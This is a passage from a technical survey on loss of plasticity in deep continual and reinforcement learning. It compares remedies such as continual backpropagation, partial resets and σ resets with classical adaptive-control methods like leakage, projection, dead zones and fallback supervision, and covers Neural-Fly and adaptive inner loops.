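*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known demonstration. Its first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart from 1,200 training images, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder, so falling test scores meant that the network was learning less well. Early on, networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear model, or worse than one, at every learning rate shown.

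A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation by continuing to train the network on old classes as it learned new ones. The 18-layer network learned to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, starting with five classes and gaining five more at a time. At each stage, the team compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

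The experiment closest to control used a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints. Dohare and colleagues trained it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Every 2 million steps, they drew a new coefficient of friction between 0.02 and 2.00, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. On average over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the friction first changed, then got worse with each change.

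Performance collapsed even when friction stayed constant. On average, it rose for about 3 million steps before the collapse, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this both to the ant forgetting a good way of walking and to its network losing the ability to relearn one. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, just before the decline begins.

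Part of the damage came from Adam, PPO's usual optimiser. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. If the gradient suddenly grows tenfold, the first average adjusts long before the second, and ten steps later each update is about 4.9 times its normal size. If both averages covered 100 steps, it would be about 0.6 times normal. Dohare and colleagues found that giving both averages the same span delayed the ant's decline but did not prevent it.

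The paper's main remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output times the size of its outgoing weights. It gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not disturb the network's output at first. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a new network needed about 125. The ant kept its performance under continual backpropagation combined with a small penalty on large weights.

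The paper states that deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue, but it is referring to the standard algorithms. Like the verdict of Rohrs and colleagues on adaptive control, this claim does not rule out modified algorithms, and the paper provides one. It also reports that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks.

### Inactive units

Researchers have proposed several causes, but *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) still describes the precise cause as unknown because none of them explains every case.

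The easiest to follow is the loss of working units. In many networks, a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to control the tank:

u = −v₁ max(0, x) + v₂ max(0, −x).

The first unit responds when the level is too high and the second when it is too low. With v₁ = v₂ = 10, this is the familiar controller u = −10x. Now suppose the tank's floor and rim keep the level between −1 and 1, and one large update changes the second unit to max(0, −x − 3). Its output is then zero at every possible level, so the pump no longer responds when the level is low. The gradient for v₂ is zero because the unit's output is zero, and the gradients for the unit's own weights are zero because small changes to them leave the output at zero. No error at any possible level can change these weights, which is why researchers call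 the unit *dead*.

Lyle and colleagues observed how units die by training a network to memorise random labels for MNIST images of handwritten digits, then shuffling the labels. At first, training on the new labels mainly removed the network's confidence in its old answers. The gradients were large, and many updates pushed a unit's weighted sum up or down for all images. Many units died in this phase, though some later recovered. Other units ended up with a positive sum for every image. Such a unit still passes gradients, but it behaves like a linear function, and a network with too many of them can represent only simple relationships.

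Widespread death of units causes loss of plasticity, because a network of dead units cannot train. However, units that pass a small signal when their sum is negative cannot die in this way, and networks built from them still lose plasticity. Dohare and colleagues also found that *dropout*, which randomly switches units off during training, worsened the loss of plasticity without increasing the share of dead units.

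### Redundant features and flat directions

A network's features can also become less varied while all its units stay active. These *features* are the outputs of its last hidden layer, and if many of them rise and fall together, the output layer has fewer distinct signals to combine. The *effective rank* measures this variety. It is 100 for 100 equally strong, unrelated features and 1 if all are copies of each other.

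Dohare and colleagues found that effective rank fell as networks lost plasticity, but other results suggest that this drop does not reliably cause the loss. They trained a network on 800 tasks in turn, each with the pixels of the MNIST digits scrambled in a new way. *Shrink and Perturb*, which shrinks all weights and adds a little noise, almost completely prevented loss of plasticity on these tasks, but its networks had a lower effective rank than those that lost plasticity under ordinary training.

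*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have high rank and still be unable to learn a task. In one example, a network's features distinguish the first 98 of 100 different inputs but are all zero for the last two, and its effective rank is 98. If the new task requires a change only on the last two inputs, every gradient is zero and the network never improves. A sufficiently wide, randomly initialised network would very probably remove almost all the error in one well-chosen step. The example is artificial, but it shows that high rank helps only if the features make the distinctions that the new task needs.

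A related account concerns *curvature*, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move. *SingularClip* (2026) reviews work that explains loss of plasticity as the network losing directions with usable curvature, sometimes with a collapse when the task changes. Moving the weights in a direction where the loss is flat does not reduce the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested how well such measures predict learning. They saved networks at many points during long training, then checked how often each measure correctly predicted which of two networks would improve more in 100 further steps, a test where guessing would be right half the time.

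| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Scrambled digits |
|---|---|---|
| effective rank of features | 70% | 87% |
| rank of the curvature matrix | 75% | 72% |
| share of active units | 68% | 39% |
| optimisation readiness | 98% | 90% |

On the scrambled digits, the network with more active units usually learned less. Wang and colleagues propose a measure called *optimisation readiness*, which multiplies the strength of the gradient on the new task by its reliability. Strength is the squared size of the gradient divided by the current loss, and reliability is the share of the gradient's average squared size that remains after removing noise. Optimisation readiness predicts learning better than the rank of the features or the share of active units because, unlike them, it uses the new task's correct answers. It is therefore a useful test of whether a network can learn a given task, but it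 doesn't explain how the network lost that ability.

### Growing weights

Weights often grow during long training, and researchers have disagreed about whether this causes loss of plasticity. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that larger weights correlated with greater plasticity loss when the network learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, but with slightly smaller plasticity loss when it learned from MNIST digits. The paper argued that a real cause should correlate consistently with plasticity loss.

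Lyle and colleagues explain how weight growth can damage a network's ability to learn even though larger weights don't always accompany greater damage. Dead or saturated units pass no gradient, so their weights stop growing. A badly damaged network can therefore have smaller weights than a moderately damaged one. Neither limiting weight growth nor normalising the inputs to units prevented every kind of loss of learning ability on its own, but combining them left almost none in image-classification tests. This is good evidence that there are several independent causes and that weight growth is one of them. The combination did not carry over fully to reinforcement learning, where penalising large weights interfered with learning Atari games.

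*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists four ways large weights could do harm: they can sharpen the curvature, saturate units, make the gradients for different data too similar, and change the effective learning rate. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examine the last of these in networks with normalisation layers, where the effect follows from geometry.

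A normalisation layer rescales the signals it receives, so doubling all the weights before it leaves the network's output unchanged. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, not its length r. The gradient is then at right angles to the vector, and its size is G/r, where G is its size at length one. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step with learning rate η adds η²G²/r² to r², whichever way the error points. If noise keeps G roughly constant, then after t steps

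r⁴ = r(0)⁴ + 2η²G²t.

Each step turns the vector by about ηG/r², so the effective learning rate is η/r². With η = 0.01 and both G and the starting length equal to 1, a million steps make the vector 3.8 times as long and the effective learning rate 14 times smaller.

This closely resembles the tank's drift. Noise keeps increasing the length of the weight vector, and nothing reduces it unless the designer adds weight decay, the counterpart of leakage. Unlike the tank's drift, this growth doesn't raise the loop gain, because a longer vector produces the same commands. The controller learns more slowly but doesn't become more aggressive. Without normalisation layers, larger weights can also make the network respond more steeply to errors, which could cause classical instability as well. The ant experiments recorded weights and rewards but not loop gain, so they cannot show whether this happened.

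The geometry may also explain why studies of normalisation disagree. Lyle and colleagues found that it helps networks stay plastic, while Dohare and colleagues found that one form of it helped at first and then made the decline steeper. Normalisation keeps each unit's inputs in a useful range, but it also makes the effective learning rate fall as the weights grow.

### Large targets for the critic

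A network can lose plasticity even while training on data that never changes. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output a fixed set of random numbers with a constant added to all of them, then gave them new numbers to learn. The larger the constant in the first task, the worse the networks did on the second. Their analysis suggests that one strong feature came to represent the constant and dwarfed the features that distinguished inputs.

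The same difficulty arises for critics in reinforcement learning. If a controller earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the long-run value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Choosing a better action for one step might change that value by only 1, so the critic has to learn small differences on top of a large constant. In a simple reinforcement learning test, Lyle and colleagues removed the problem by having the critic output probabilities over a grid of values instead of a single number. A critic whose estimates diverge creates ever larger targets for itself, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* treats this divergence as one cause of severe plasticity loss.

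### Shrinking exploration noise

With continuous commands, PPO usually learns the standard deviation, σ, of its exploration noise, and σ can shrink too early in training. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) proposed this as a cause of the lost ability to learn, one that lies largely outside the network's features.

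Suppose the command a is drawn from a bell curve whose mean μ is the network's output and whose standard deviation is σ. The logarithm of that command's probability then contains the term −(a − μ)²/(2σ²). Its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ², typically about 1/σ in size, and its curvature is 1/σ². When σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become ten times as large and curvature a hundred times as large. Gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a rate that was a fiftieth of this limit becomes twice the limit. Excessive gain causes this instability, but it occurs in the training process rather than in the loop between controller and plant.

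Grieco and colleagues prove corresponding bounds for PPO under mild conditions and show that the rank of the curvature matrix falls as σ approaches zero. To check that σ was responsible, they reset it every 500 iterations while training a simulated robot arm, changing nothing else. Gradients and curvature changed with σ at about the predicted rates. Sharp curvature and low curvature rank can therefore be effects of vanishing noise rather than independent causes of the decline.

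They then repeated the ant experiment over 100 runs and recorded σ, which the *Nature* paper had not reported. Under standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward, but it stayed larger in runs with a penalty on large weights. When they copied the values of σ from those runs into standard PPO, with no penalty and no replacement of units, the ant performed about as well as it had with the penalty. With exploration noise switched off for the final test, continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower than either the penalty or the copied σ values, reversing the original ranking.

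In another run, they let σ shrink as usual but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². This prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. This is probably because a controller that hardly varies its commands collects little information about better ones, which control engineers would call weak excitation. A new network with the same small σ would have the same difficulty, so this part of the decline is not loss of plasticity as Lyle and colleagues define it.

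Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can explain why the remedies they studied work. Their evidence supports this for PPO on the ant, but σ cannot be the general explanation, because networks that classify photographs lose plasticity without any exploration noise.

Their last test used a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. All training took place in simulation, where policies first learned to move the arm's hand to a target position and orientation. The team then locked the joint at the base and continued training. Over 30 runs, policies learned the changed task much faster if σ was first reset to its initial value of 1. On the real arm, a policy trained with this reset averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, where 0.1 is a perfect score. Policies trained without the reset averaged between −0.009 and −0.013. The team tested only one policy from each training method on the real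 arm, so the simulation provides the stronger evidence for the reset.

### Resets that cause their own trouble

Replacing units restores the ability to learn but also disturbs a working controller. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) tested this on a similar simulated ant for 400 million steps, eight times as long as the constant-friction experiment in *Nature*. They changed the friction every 20 million steps.

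Every 1,000 updates, their method pulls each unit's incoming weights towards new random values and its outgoing weights towards zero, without ever replacing a unit outright. How strongly it pulls depends on the unit's usefulness, measured by the average size of its gradients. On the ant, units of average usefulness or below moved 1.5% of the way, and a unit 20% more useful than average moved about 0.1%. The table gives the average return over 15 runs, leaving out the best and worst quarters.

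| Method | Highest return | Return at 400 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |
| continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| ReGraMa, full resets of units with small gradients | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| ReDo, full resets of units with low activity | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Shrink and Perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| Adam, no resets | 8,034 | −1,921 |

McCutcheon and colleagues counted a policy collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for 4 million steps. By this measure, only partial resets avoided collapse in all 15 runs. They also avoided it in every run when the threshold was lowered to 4,000, while Adam and every full-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either, but their returns rarely rose high enough to fall that far.

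Full resets were clearly better than no resets by the end, so they did not cause the whole problem. But they appeared to add instability, since gradients fluctuated more under full resets and strengthening the pull in the partial method lowered its highest return. McCutcheon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully determine from their measurements how partial resets prevent collapse. They also tuned continual backpropagation to replace units at 30 times the rate used for the *Nature* ant, which could have made its resets more disruptive.

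Resetting an entire network is even more disruptive. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid the sudden drop in performance by keeping two networks, one controlling the robot while the other learns from the recorded experience. At fixed intervals they swap roles, and the network that was controlling the robot restarts from random weights. In simulated control tasks, average performance over the whole of training was about 12% higher than with ordinary full resets. A machine would need enough memory for the recordings and enough computing power to train the second network.

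### A milder loss over 10 billion steps

Loss of plasticity is not always severe. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated cooks to prepare and deliver soup in ten kitchens, one after another, and repeated the sequence up to ten times, which took 10 billion steps. Their measure of lost learning performance was zero for the first pass, 0.17 after three passes and 0.20 after ten. The share of inactive units rose from 41% to 51%. Tomilin and colleagues describe the loss as notably smaller than in earlier studies.

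They suggest that separate output layers for each kitchen protected the shared part of the network, but they did not test whether those layers preserved plasticity. The test was also easier than its number of steps suggests, because the kitchen changed only about 100 times, compared with 2,000 task changes in the ImageNet experiment, and the cooks kept returning to the same ten kitchens.

A learner can forget almost everything it knew and still be able to learn. In the same benchmark, cooks trained on one kitchen after another, without any method for retaining old skills, averaged 0.05 across all the kitchens at the end, on a scale where 1 matches the best possible performance of a single cook. The best retention method scored 1.75.

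### Does adaptive control have a counterpart?

Classical adaptive controllers can also stop learning. *Recursive least squares*, a standard method of estimating a plant's parameters, shows this most simply when it estimates one constant from repeated measurements y:

estimate(t) = estimate(t−1) + P(t) [y(t) − estimate(t−1)]

1/P(t) = λ/P(t−1) + 1.

P determines how far each new measurement moves the estimate. A *forgetting factor* λ below 1 reduces the influence of old measurements. When λ = 1, all measurements have equal weight, 1/P equals the number of measurements, and the estimate is their average. After 10,000 measurements of a constant, P is 0.0001. If the true value then jumps, the estimator needs another 10,000 measurements to move halfway to the new value. The table shows the effect of forgetting.

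| Forgetting factor | P after 10,000 measurements | Measurements to learn half of a jump | Error from noise, relative to one measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 693 | 2.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 69 | 7.1% |

So adaptive control has a counterpart to loss of plasticity, with similar symptoms but a different cause. Without forgetting, the estimator responds slowly because its formula assumes that the true value never changes. If that is correct, it is best to give little weight to each new measurement. A network that has lost plasticity also learns slowly, but nothing in its training assumes that the data will stay the same.

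Least squares is also much easier to fix. An engineer can set P back to 100, and the next measurement moves the estimate 99% of the way to the new value. With several parameters, P becomes a matrix, and resetting it doesn't change the current estimates. Resetting works because the estimator multiplies its parameters by fixed signals that the designer chose, and those signals are as informative after 10,000 measurements as they were at the start.

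A network learns its own signals, and they can deteriorate. In the two-unit tank controller, least squares could estimate v₁ and v₂ while the units stayed fixed. Once the second unit has died, its output is always zero, so the measurements contain no information about v₂. Resetting P would make the estimator responsive again, but it wouldn't restore that information. That requires changing the unit itself, which in a large network with many partly useful units risks damaging what the controller already does well.

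Some of the ways networks lose the ability to learn are closer to the least-squares case. If growing weights before a normalisation layer have reduced the effective learning rate, shrinking them all by the same factor restores it without changing the network's output. Another example comes from *elastic weight consolidation*, which prevents forgetting by penalising changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. The original version adds up these penalties over all tasks, much as 1/P adds up measurements when λ = 1. A later version lets old penalties fade, as a forgetting factor does with old measurements. In a comparison by Tomilin and colleagues, the two versions scored about the same after 10 kitchens (1.60 and 1.55), but after 100 kitchens the original scored 0.23 and the fading version 1.45.

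## Which classical remedies carry over to learned controllers?

Network training has counterparts to the forgetting factor that keeps least squares responsive and to most of the protections against drift. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* compares the update rules of the two fields, and some of them match term by term. But matching rules don't ensure the same guarantees, because the error that drives the update arises differently in each field.

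Most training methods in machine learning were designed for prediction problems, where the error is e = (θ − Θ)φ, φ is the input signal, θ is the adjusted parameter and Θ is its ideal value. The error immediately shows how wrong the parameter is, and a small gradient step reduces it. In a control loop, the same product passes through the plant's dynamics before a sensor measures the result. Lag may have reversed its sign by then, so the classical proofs restrict the plant's phase lag.

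### Leakage and weight decay

Leakage adds a pull towards zero to the adaptive law:

dθ/dt = −γ(∇L + σθ).

Here L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, γ the speed of adaptation and σ the strength of the pull. In machine learning, an L2 penalty adds σθ²/2 to the loss, and the gradient of that term is the same σθ. Under plain gradient descent this is *weight decay*, which practitioners use mainly to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely.

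Classical leakage guarantees bounded parameters, but Vernade and colleagues point out that it can leave an error whose size depends on quantities the designer doesn't know. Leakage also bounds the weights of a deep network. If the gradient never exceeds G, the weights cannot settle further from zero than G/σ. But small weights do not ensure a low loop gain, because the gains of successive layers multiply. Six layers that each amplify a signal at most 1.5 times can together amplify it 11 times. At 1.7 times each, they can amplify it 24 times, which is above the tank's stability limit of 20.

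The pull towards zero can also do harm. If the inflow to the tank stops and the level reaches its target, the stronger leakage from the first section lowers the gain from 10 to 1 in about 38 minutes. An integrator tolerates this, but the feedback would eventually become too weak to stabilize a plant that is unstable on its own. A variant called *e-modification* multiplies the pull by the size of the error, so the pull vanishes when the error is zero. Ordinary weight decay continues regardless of the error. A learner can instead pull its weights towards their values at deployment, although this reduced the reward when Alfarra and colleagues tried it on a simulated robot.

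### Projection and norm limits

Classical projection, which Hussain and colleagues used to cap the gain, multiplies an outward update between an inner limit θ₁ and an outer limit θ₂ by

(θ₂² − θ²)/(θ₂² − θ₁²),

which falls from one to zero. The usual version in machine learning takes the full step, then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Both keep the parameter inside the permitted set. If the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and includes the ideal parameter, projection never moves the parameter further from the ideal. The Lyapunov proof therefore still works.

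For the tank's single gain, the permitted set is an interval below 20. Choosing a permitted set is harder for even a tiny network. Suppose the controller is u = −w₁w₂x, so its gain is the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 15) and (15, 1) both give a safe gain of 15, but their midpoint, (8, 8), gives a gain of 64. The safe set is therefore not convex, and an engineer who wants the classical proof has to choose a convex part of it. Keeping both weights between 0 and 4.4 would work, but it excludes both pairs above.

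Engineers can cap the slope of a deep network by limiting the norm of each layer. A low enough cap rules out excessive gain, but the network may still respond too weakly or in the wrong direction. Gradient clipping gives weaker protection, since ten thousand clipped steps of 0.001 in the same direction still move a weight by 10.

### Dead zones and skipped updates

A dead zone applies the normal update only when the error exceeds d₀ + ε, where d₀ is the largest error the designer expects disturbances to cause and ε is a small margin. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* compares this with early stopping, which ends training when the error on separate validation data starts to rise. Both keep a learner from fitting noise, but early stopping leaves the policy frozen, while a dead zone lets adaptation resume when the error grows again. Memento, the video-streaming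 system that retrained only when its stored data had changed enough, is closer to a dead zone.

A dead zone skips updates when the error is small, which prevents drift in any network, but choosing which error to use is difficult. The tank's tracking error is a physical distance, and an engineer can estimate how much of it the inflow causes. An actor-critic learner has a temporal-difference error, which can be small even under a bad policy if the critic predicts that policy's results accurately. A dead zone based on that error would stop learning while control was still poor.

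The classical method also leaves an error as large as the threshold. Vernade and colleagues describe a recent design, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, that can make the remaining error arbitrarily small even when the plant's parameters are very uncertain.

### Normalisation by signal or by gradient

Normalised adaptive laws divide the update by a measure of the input signal, commonly 1 + μφ². In a prediction problem with one parameter, each step then multiplies the parameter error by

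1 − γφ²/(1 + μφ²).

With γ = 0.1 and a signal of 5, an update without the division multiplies the error by −1.5, so the error grows at every step. With the division and μ = 0.1, the factor is 0.29 and the error shrinks. Any γ below 2μ prevents this growth, whatever the size of the signal. For a related law that also adjusts its gain from past signals, the comparison paper notes that nobody has proved stability when the error passes through a plant.

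Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient instead. The gradient contains the error as well as the signal, so a small gradient that keeps its sign produces about as large a step as a big one. This can make drift worse. In the tank, the gradient learner that relies on the settled-level formula slows down as its gain rises, and takes 37,500 seconds to go from a gain of 10 to the stability limit of 20. If its steps stayed at their initial size, it would take only 10,000 seconds. Adam also protects less reliably against sudden large gradients, as the simulated ant's training showed.

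### Slow adaptation and falling learning rates

Slower adaptation cures instabilities that come from overly large steps, but only postpones a steady drift in the wrong direction.

Machine learning often goes further and reduces the learning rate throughout training. Suppose the tank's adaptation speed falls as g/t, starting at t = 1 second. The drift equation becomes

k³ = k(0)³ + 3gd² ln t.

With g = d = 1 and a starting gain of 1, the gain reaches only about 3.8 after a year. The drift has practically stopped, but the controller now adapts about 30 million times more slowly than at the start, so it could barely respond to a new disturbance or a changed pump. A falling rate works when the data stay the same, so it is a poor fit for a continual learner, which is meant to handle changing data.

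### Supervision with a fallback

A supervisor checks the controller that the update rule produces, without changing the rule. If the controller fails, the supervisor replaces it with one that has passed. Release tests with rollback do the same for successive trained networks.

Replacement carries a risk of its own, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can destabilise a loop, as it did with the tank's gains of 4 and 10. The classical protection is a *dwell time*, a minimum wait between switches. Suppose the closed loop under every approved controller has eigenvalues no larger than λ < 1, and each switch multiplies the Lyapunov function by at most μ. The condition for stability is then a wait, in steps, longer than

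ln μ / ln(1/λ).

*AURORA* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) uses this rule in a supervisor that redesigns controllers with language models. For one linear model of a space-station component, λ was 0.96 and μ was 3.2, so the required wait was 29 steps. The language models work offline, outside the fast loop, while the current controller keeps running. The system checks each new version's stability and robustness margins before using it, and returns to the last verified controller if two redesigns fail.

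The supervisor also tries to identify whether control has got worse because the simplified model no longer covers the plant's motion, the parameters have drifted, or the controller is inadequate despite an accurate model. It identified the cause correctly in 91% of 150 simulated faults across five systems. Parameter drift was the hardest to recognise, at 84%.

The stability theorem covers only linear models. The redesign begins only when the tracking error rises, so it would miss the tank's slow drift, which lowers the error. A separate check for growing oscillations would respond after the loop had become unstable. Switching to a fallback controller works for any kind of network, since the supervisor needs no access to the weights, but it is only as safe as the fallback controller is on the plant in its current state.

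### What each remedy can act on

Five of the six remedies change how something accumulates, so they don't apply to a frozen policy, which accumulates nothing in operation. Norm limits during training can still reduce steep slopes in the policy, but they cannot adjust it to later changes such as a worn pump. In an in-context adapter, the remedies have to act on the write rule.

| Remedy | Frozen policy | In-context adapter | Continual learner |
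|---|---|---|---|
| leakage | nothing to act on | old memory fades | weight decay |
| projection | nothing to act on | bounded memory | limits on weights or layer norms |
| dead zone | nothing to act on | a gate skips some writes | skipped updates |
| normalisation | nothing to act on | entries rescaled before writing | updates scaled by signal or gradient |
| slow adaptation | nothing to act on | a cap on how fast memory can change the gain | small learning rate |
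| supervision | switch to a fallback | wipe the memory or switch to a fallback | restore earlier weights or switch to a fallback |

The summary that stayed stable in long maze runs replaced its old contents with bounded values. Engineers can rely on such a limit only if they build it into the architecture. For example, a GRU can learn to let old evidence fade, but it can also learn to keep a number almost unchanged for as long as it runs.

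All six remedies apply to a continual learner, yet none of them revives dead units as resets do.

### Neural-Fly adapts only the last layer

The proofs fail mainly because a network is nonlinear in its weights, so one solution is to freeze the nonlinear part. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) does this for a 2.6 kg drone. The product φa models the aerodynamic force that the drone's basic equations omit. The frozen deep network computes the features φ from the drone's motion, and the coefficients a depend on the wind.

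The training data came from 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. For each batch, the training procedure fitted the coefficients by least squares, then improved the features. A second network predicted the wind from the features, and training rewarded features that made this prediction difficult. Information about the wind therefore had to go into the coefficients.

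In flight the features are fixed, and the estimated coefficients â follow

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term is leakage. The second reduces the difference between the predicted force φâ and the measured force y, and R sets how much weight the law gives that measurement. The third responds to the tracking error s, which combines errors in position and velocity. The matrix P sets the speed of learning, as in recursive least squares, and its update keeps it from shrinking to zero.

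O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value over time of

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|).

Here d is the force that no combination of the features can reproduce, ε is measurement noise, and a is the set of best coefficients for the current wind. The term λ|a| is the error that leakage adds, and |da/dt| measures how fast the wind changes. The proof does not require persistent excitation.

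The table gives mean position errors in centimetres over six laps of a figure of eight. INDI and L1 adaptive control estimate the missing force directly, without learned features.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | 8.5 m/s, varying by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| integral control | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
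| Neural-Fly's law, constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Using constant features isolates the effect of the adaptive law, and replacing them with learned features lowered the error in every wind. The learned features also worked at twice the highest wind speed in training. Features learned on a drone about half as heavy worked almost as well, so a moderate mismatch between drones does little harm.

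Six laps take only 38 seconds, which is too short to test the protection against slow drift, so only the theorem supports that claim. In the theorem's equations, the commanded force acts instantly. The real drone has to tilt first, and its computing and communication delays alone were often 30 milliseconds. The tank's designer left out the same kind of lag.

The other remaining danger is that the features no longer fit. A damaged propeller might produce forces that no mixture of the features can express. The theorem's error bound is then larger, and it may not be finite if the missing force grows with the drone's motion. O'Connell (2023) describes a later method, built on Neural-Fly, that handles a wider range of conditions, including complete actuator failures.

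Adapting every layer could in principle create new features. O'Connell and colleagues rejected this because the onboard computer could not update every layer at the speed of the control loop, and because the network's outputs might become unpredictable and destabilise the drone.

### An adaptive loop beneath a learned policy

The learned part can also set the desired behavior, while a classical controller makes the plant follow it. In *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches*, Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues (2021) train a policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated reference system, then freeze it. In operation, the policy controls the reference system, and an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant follow the same path.

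Let e be the difference between the plant's state and the reference state, and let Φ contain the policy's command and other known signals. The inner loop is

u = θΦ

dξ/dt = −γBᵀPeΦᵀ

dθ/dt = −β(θ − ξ)(1 + μΦᵀΦ).

The matrix B describes how commands act on the plant, and P comes from the Lyapunov function. The intermediate parameter ξ accumulates the product of error and signal, as in an ordinary adaptive law. The working parameter θ follows ξ, and follows it faster when the signals are large. The theorem guarantees that all signals stay bounded from any starting state and that e tends to zero, provided that

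- sensors measure the plant's whole state;
- unknown forces act through the same channels as the commands and are linear in the unknown parameters, with known basis functions;
- actuator faults weaken the commands without reversing them; and
- the policy keeps the reference system bounded.

A second theorem allows for a bounded approximation error from the basis functions. The adaptive law then needs a leakage-like term, and the guaranteed bound on e depends on both that error and the size of the ideal parameters. Limits on the commands weaken the result further. If the plant is unstable on its own, boundedness holds only for initial conditions within a limited region.

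Annaswamy and colleagues simulated a drone landing on a moving platform. When the drone's mass, length and inertia varied by up to 25%, the policy alone landed in 48% of trials. Adding an adaptive inner loop raised this to 82%, while a policy trained with domain randomisation landed in 75%. A meta-learned policy that had trained on the same variations did best, at 88%. The order changed when one propeller lost part of its thrust, a fault the meta-learned policy had not trained on.

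| Thrust lost by one propeller | Policy alone | Meta-learned policy | Policy with adaptive inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The inner loop needs no prior exposure to a fault, as long as the fault has the assumed form. This is a clear advantage over a memory trained on a fixed range of plants. However, the comparison does not test the theorem under its exact conditions, because the inner loop's design is based on a linear model and the test uses a nonlinear one.

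The design also does not correct the policy's own mistakes. If the policy chooses a bad path, the inner loop follows it. A path planned for an undamaged drone may be a poor choice for a damaged one, and Annaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their controller is not optimal for the changed plant.

### The half-cheetah with looser joints

Vernade and colleagues tried a similar combination in 2026 on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. They used soft actor-critic to train a policy that output desired joint angles, which a simple controller at each joint turned into torques. After training they froze the policy, and 200,000 steps into deployment they halved the friction in every joint.

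With a standard policy that commanded torques directly, the robot slowed sharply. Commanding angles through a fixed joint controller helped only slightly. When a model-reference adaptive law adjusted the joint controllers, the robot recovered its performance without any change to the policy's weights.

The designers had to restrict the adaptation heavily. They fitted a linear reference model to 200,000 steps of normal running. Because they knew only friction would change, they adapted only the gain on joint speed. They set its adaptation rate to 0.0000001 to avoid instability and kept the gain between −0.3 and 0.3.

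The robot's feet strike the ground in ways that a linear model cannot reproduce, so the ordinary tracking error became large and uninformative. Vernade and colleagues replaced it with the one-step-ahead prediction error. This change in effect restarts the reference model from the robot's true state at every step, but it breaks the proof behind the classical stability guarantee.

The experiment is good evidence that a small adaptive part can keep a frozen policy working after a change of the expected kind. But ground contacts would cause prediction errors even on an unchanged robot, so the adaptation law would keep accumulating error. The limit of 0.3 keeps the resulting drift small. A broken joint or a new surface might require a different gait, which adjusting the joint gains could not produce.

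### LILAD guarantees a stable prediction

*LILAD*, which predicts a system's motion from a short record, uses its learned Lyapunov function V to correct the raw prediction G(x) of the next state. At each step, V must fall to at most a fixed fraction β of its value. If G(x) violates this, the method multiplies it by the largest number γ between 0 and 1 for which

V(γG(x)) = βV(x).

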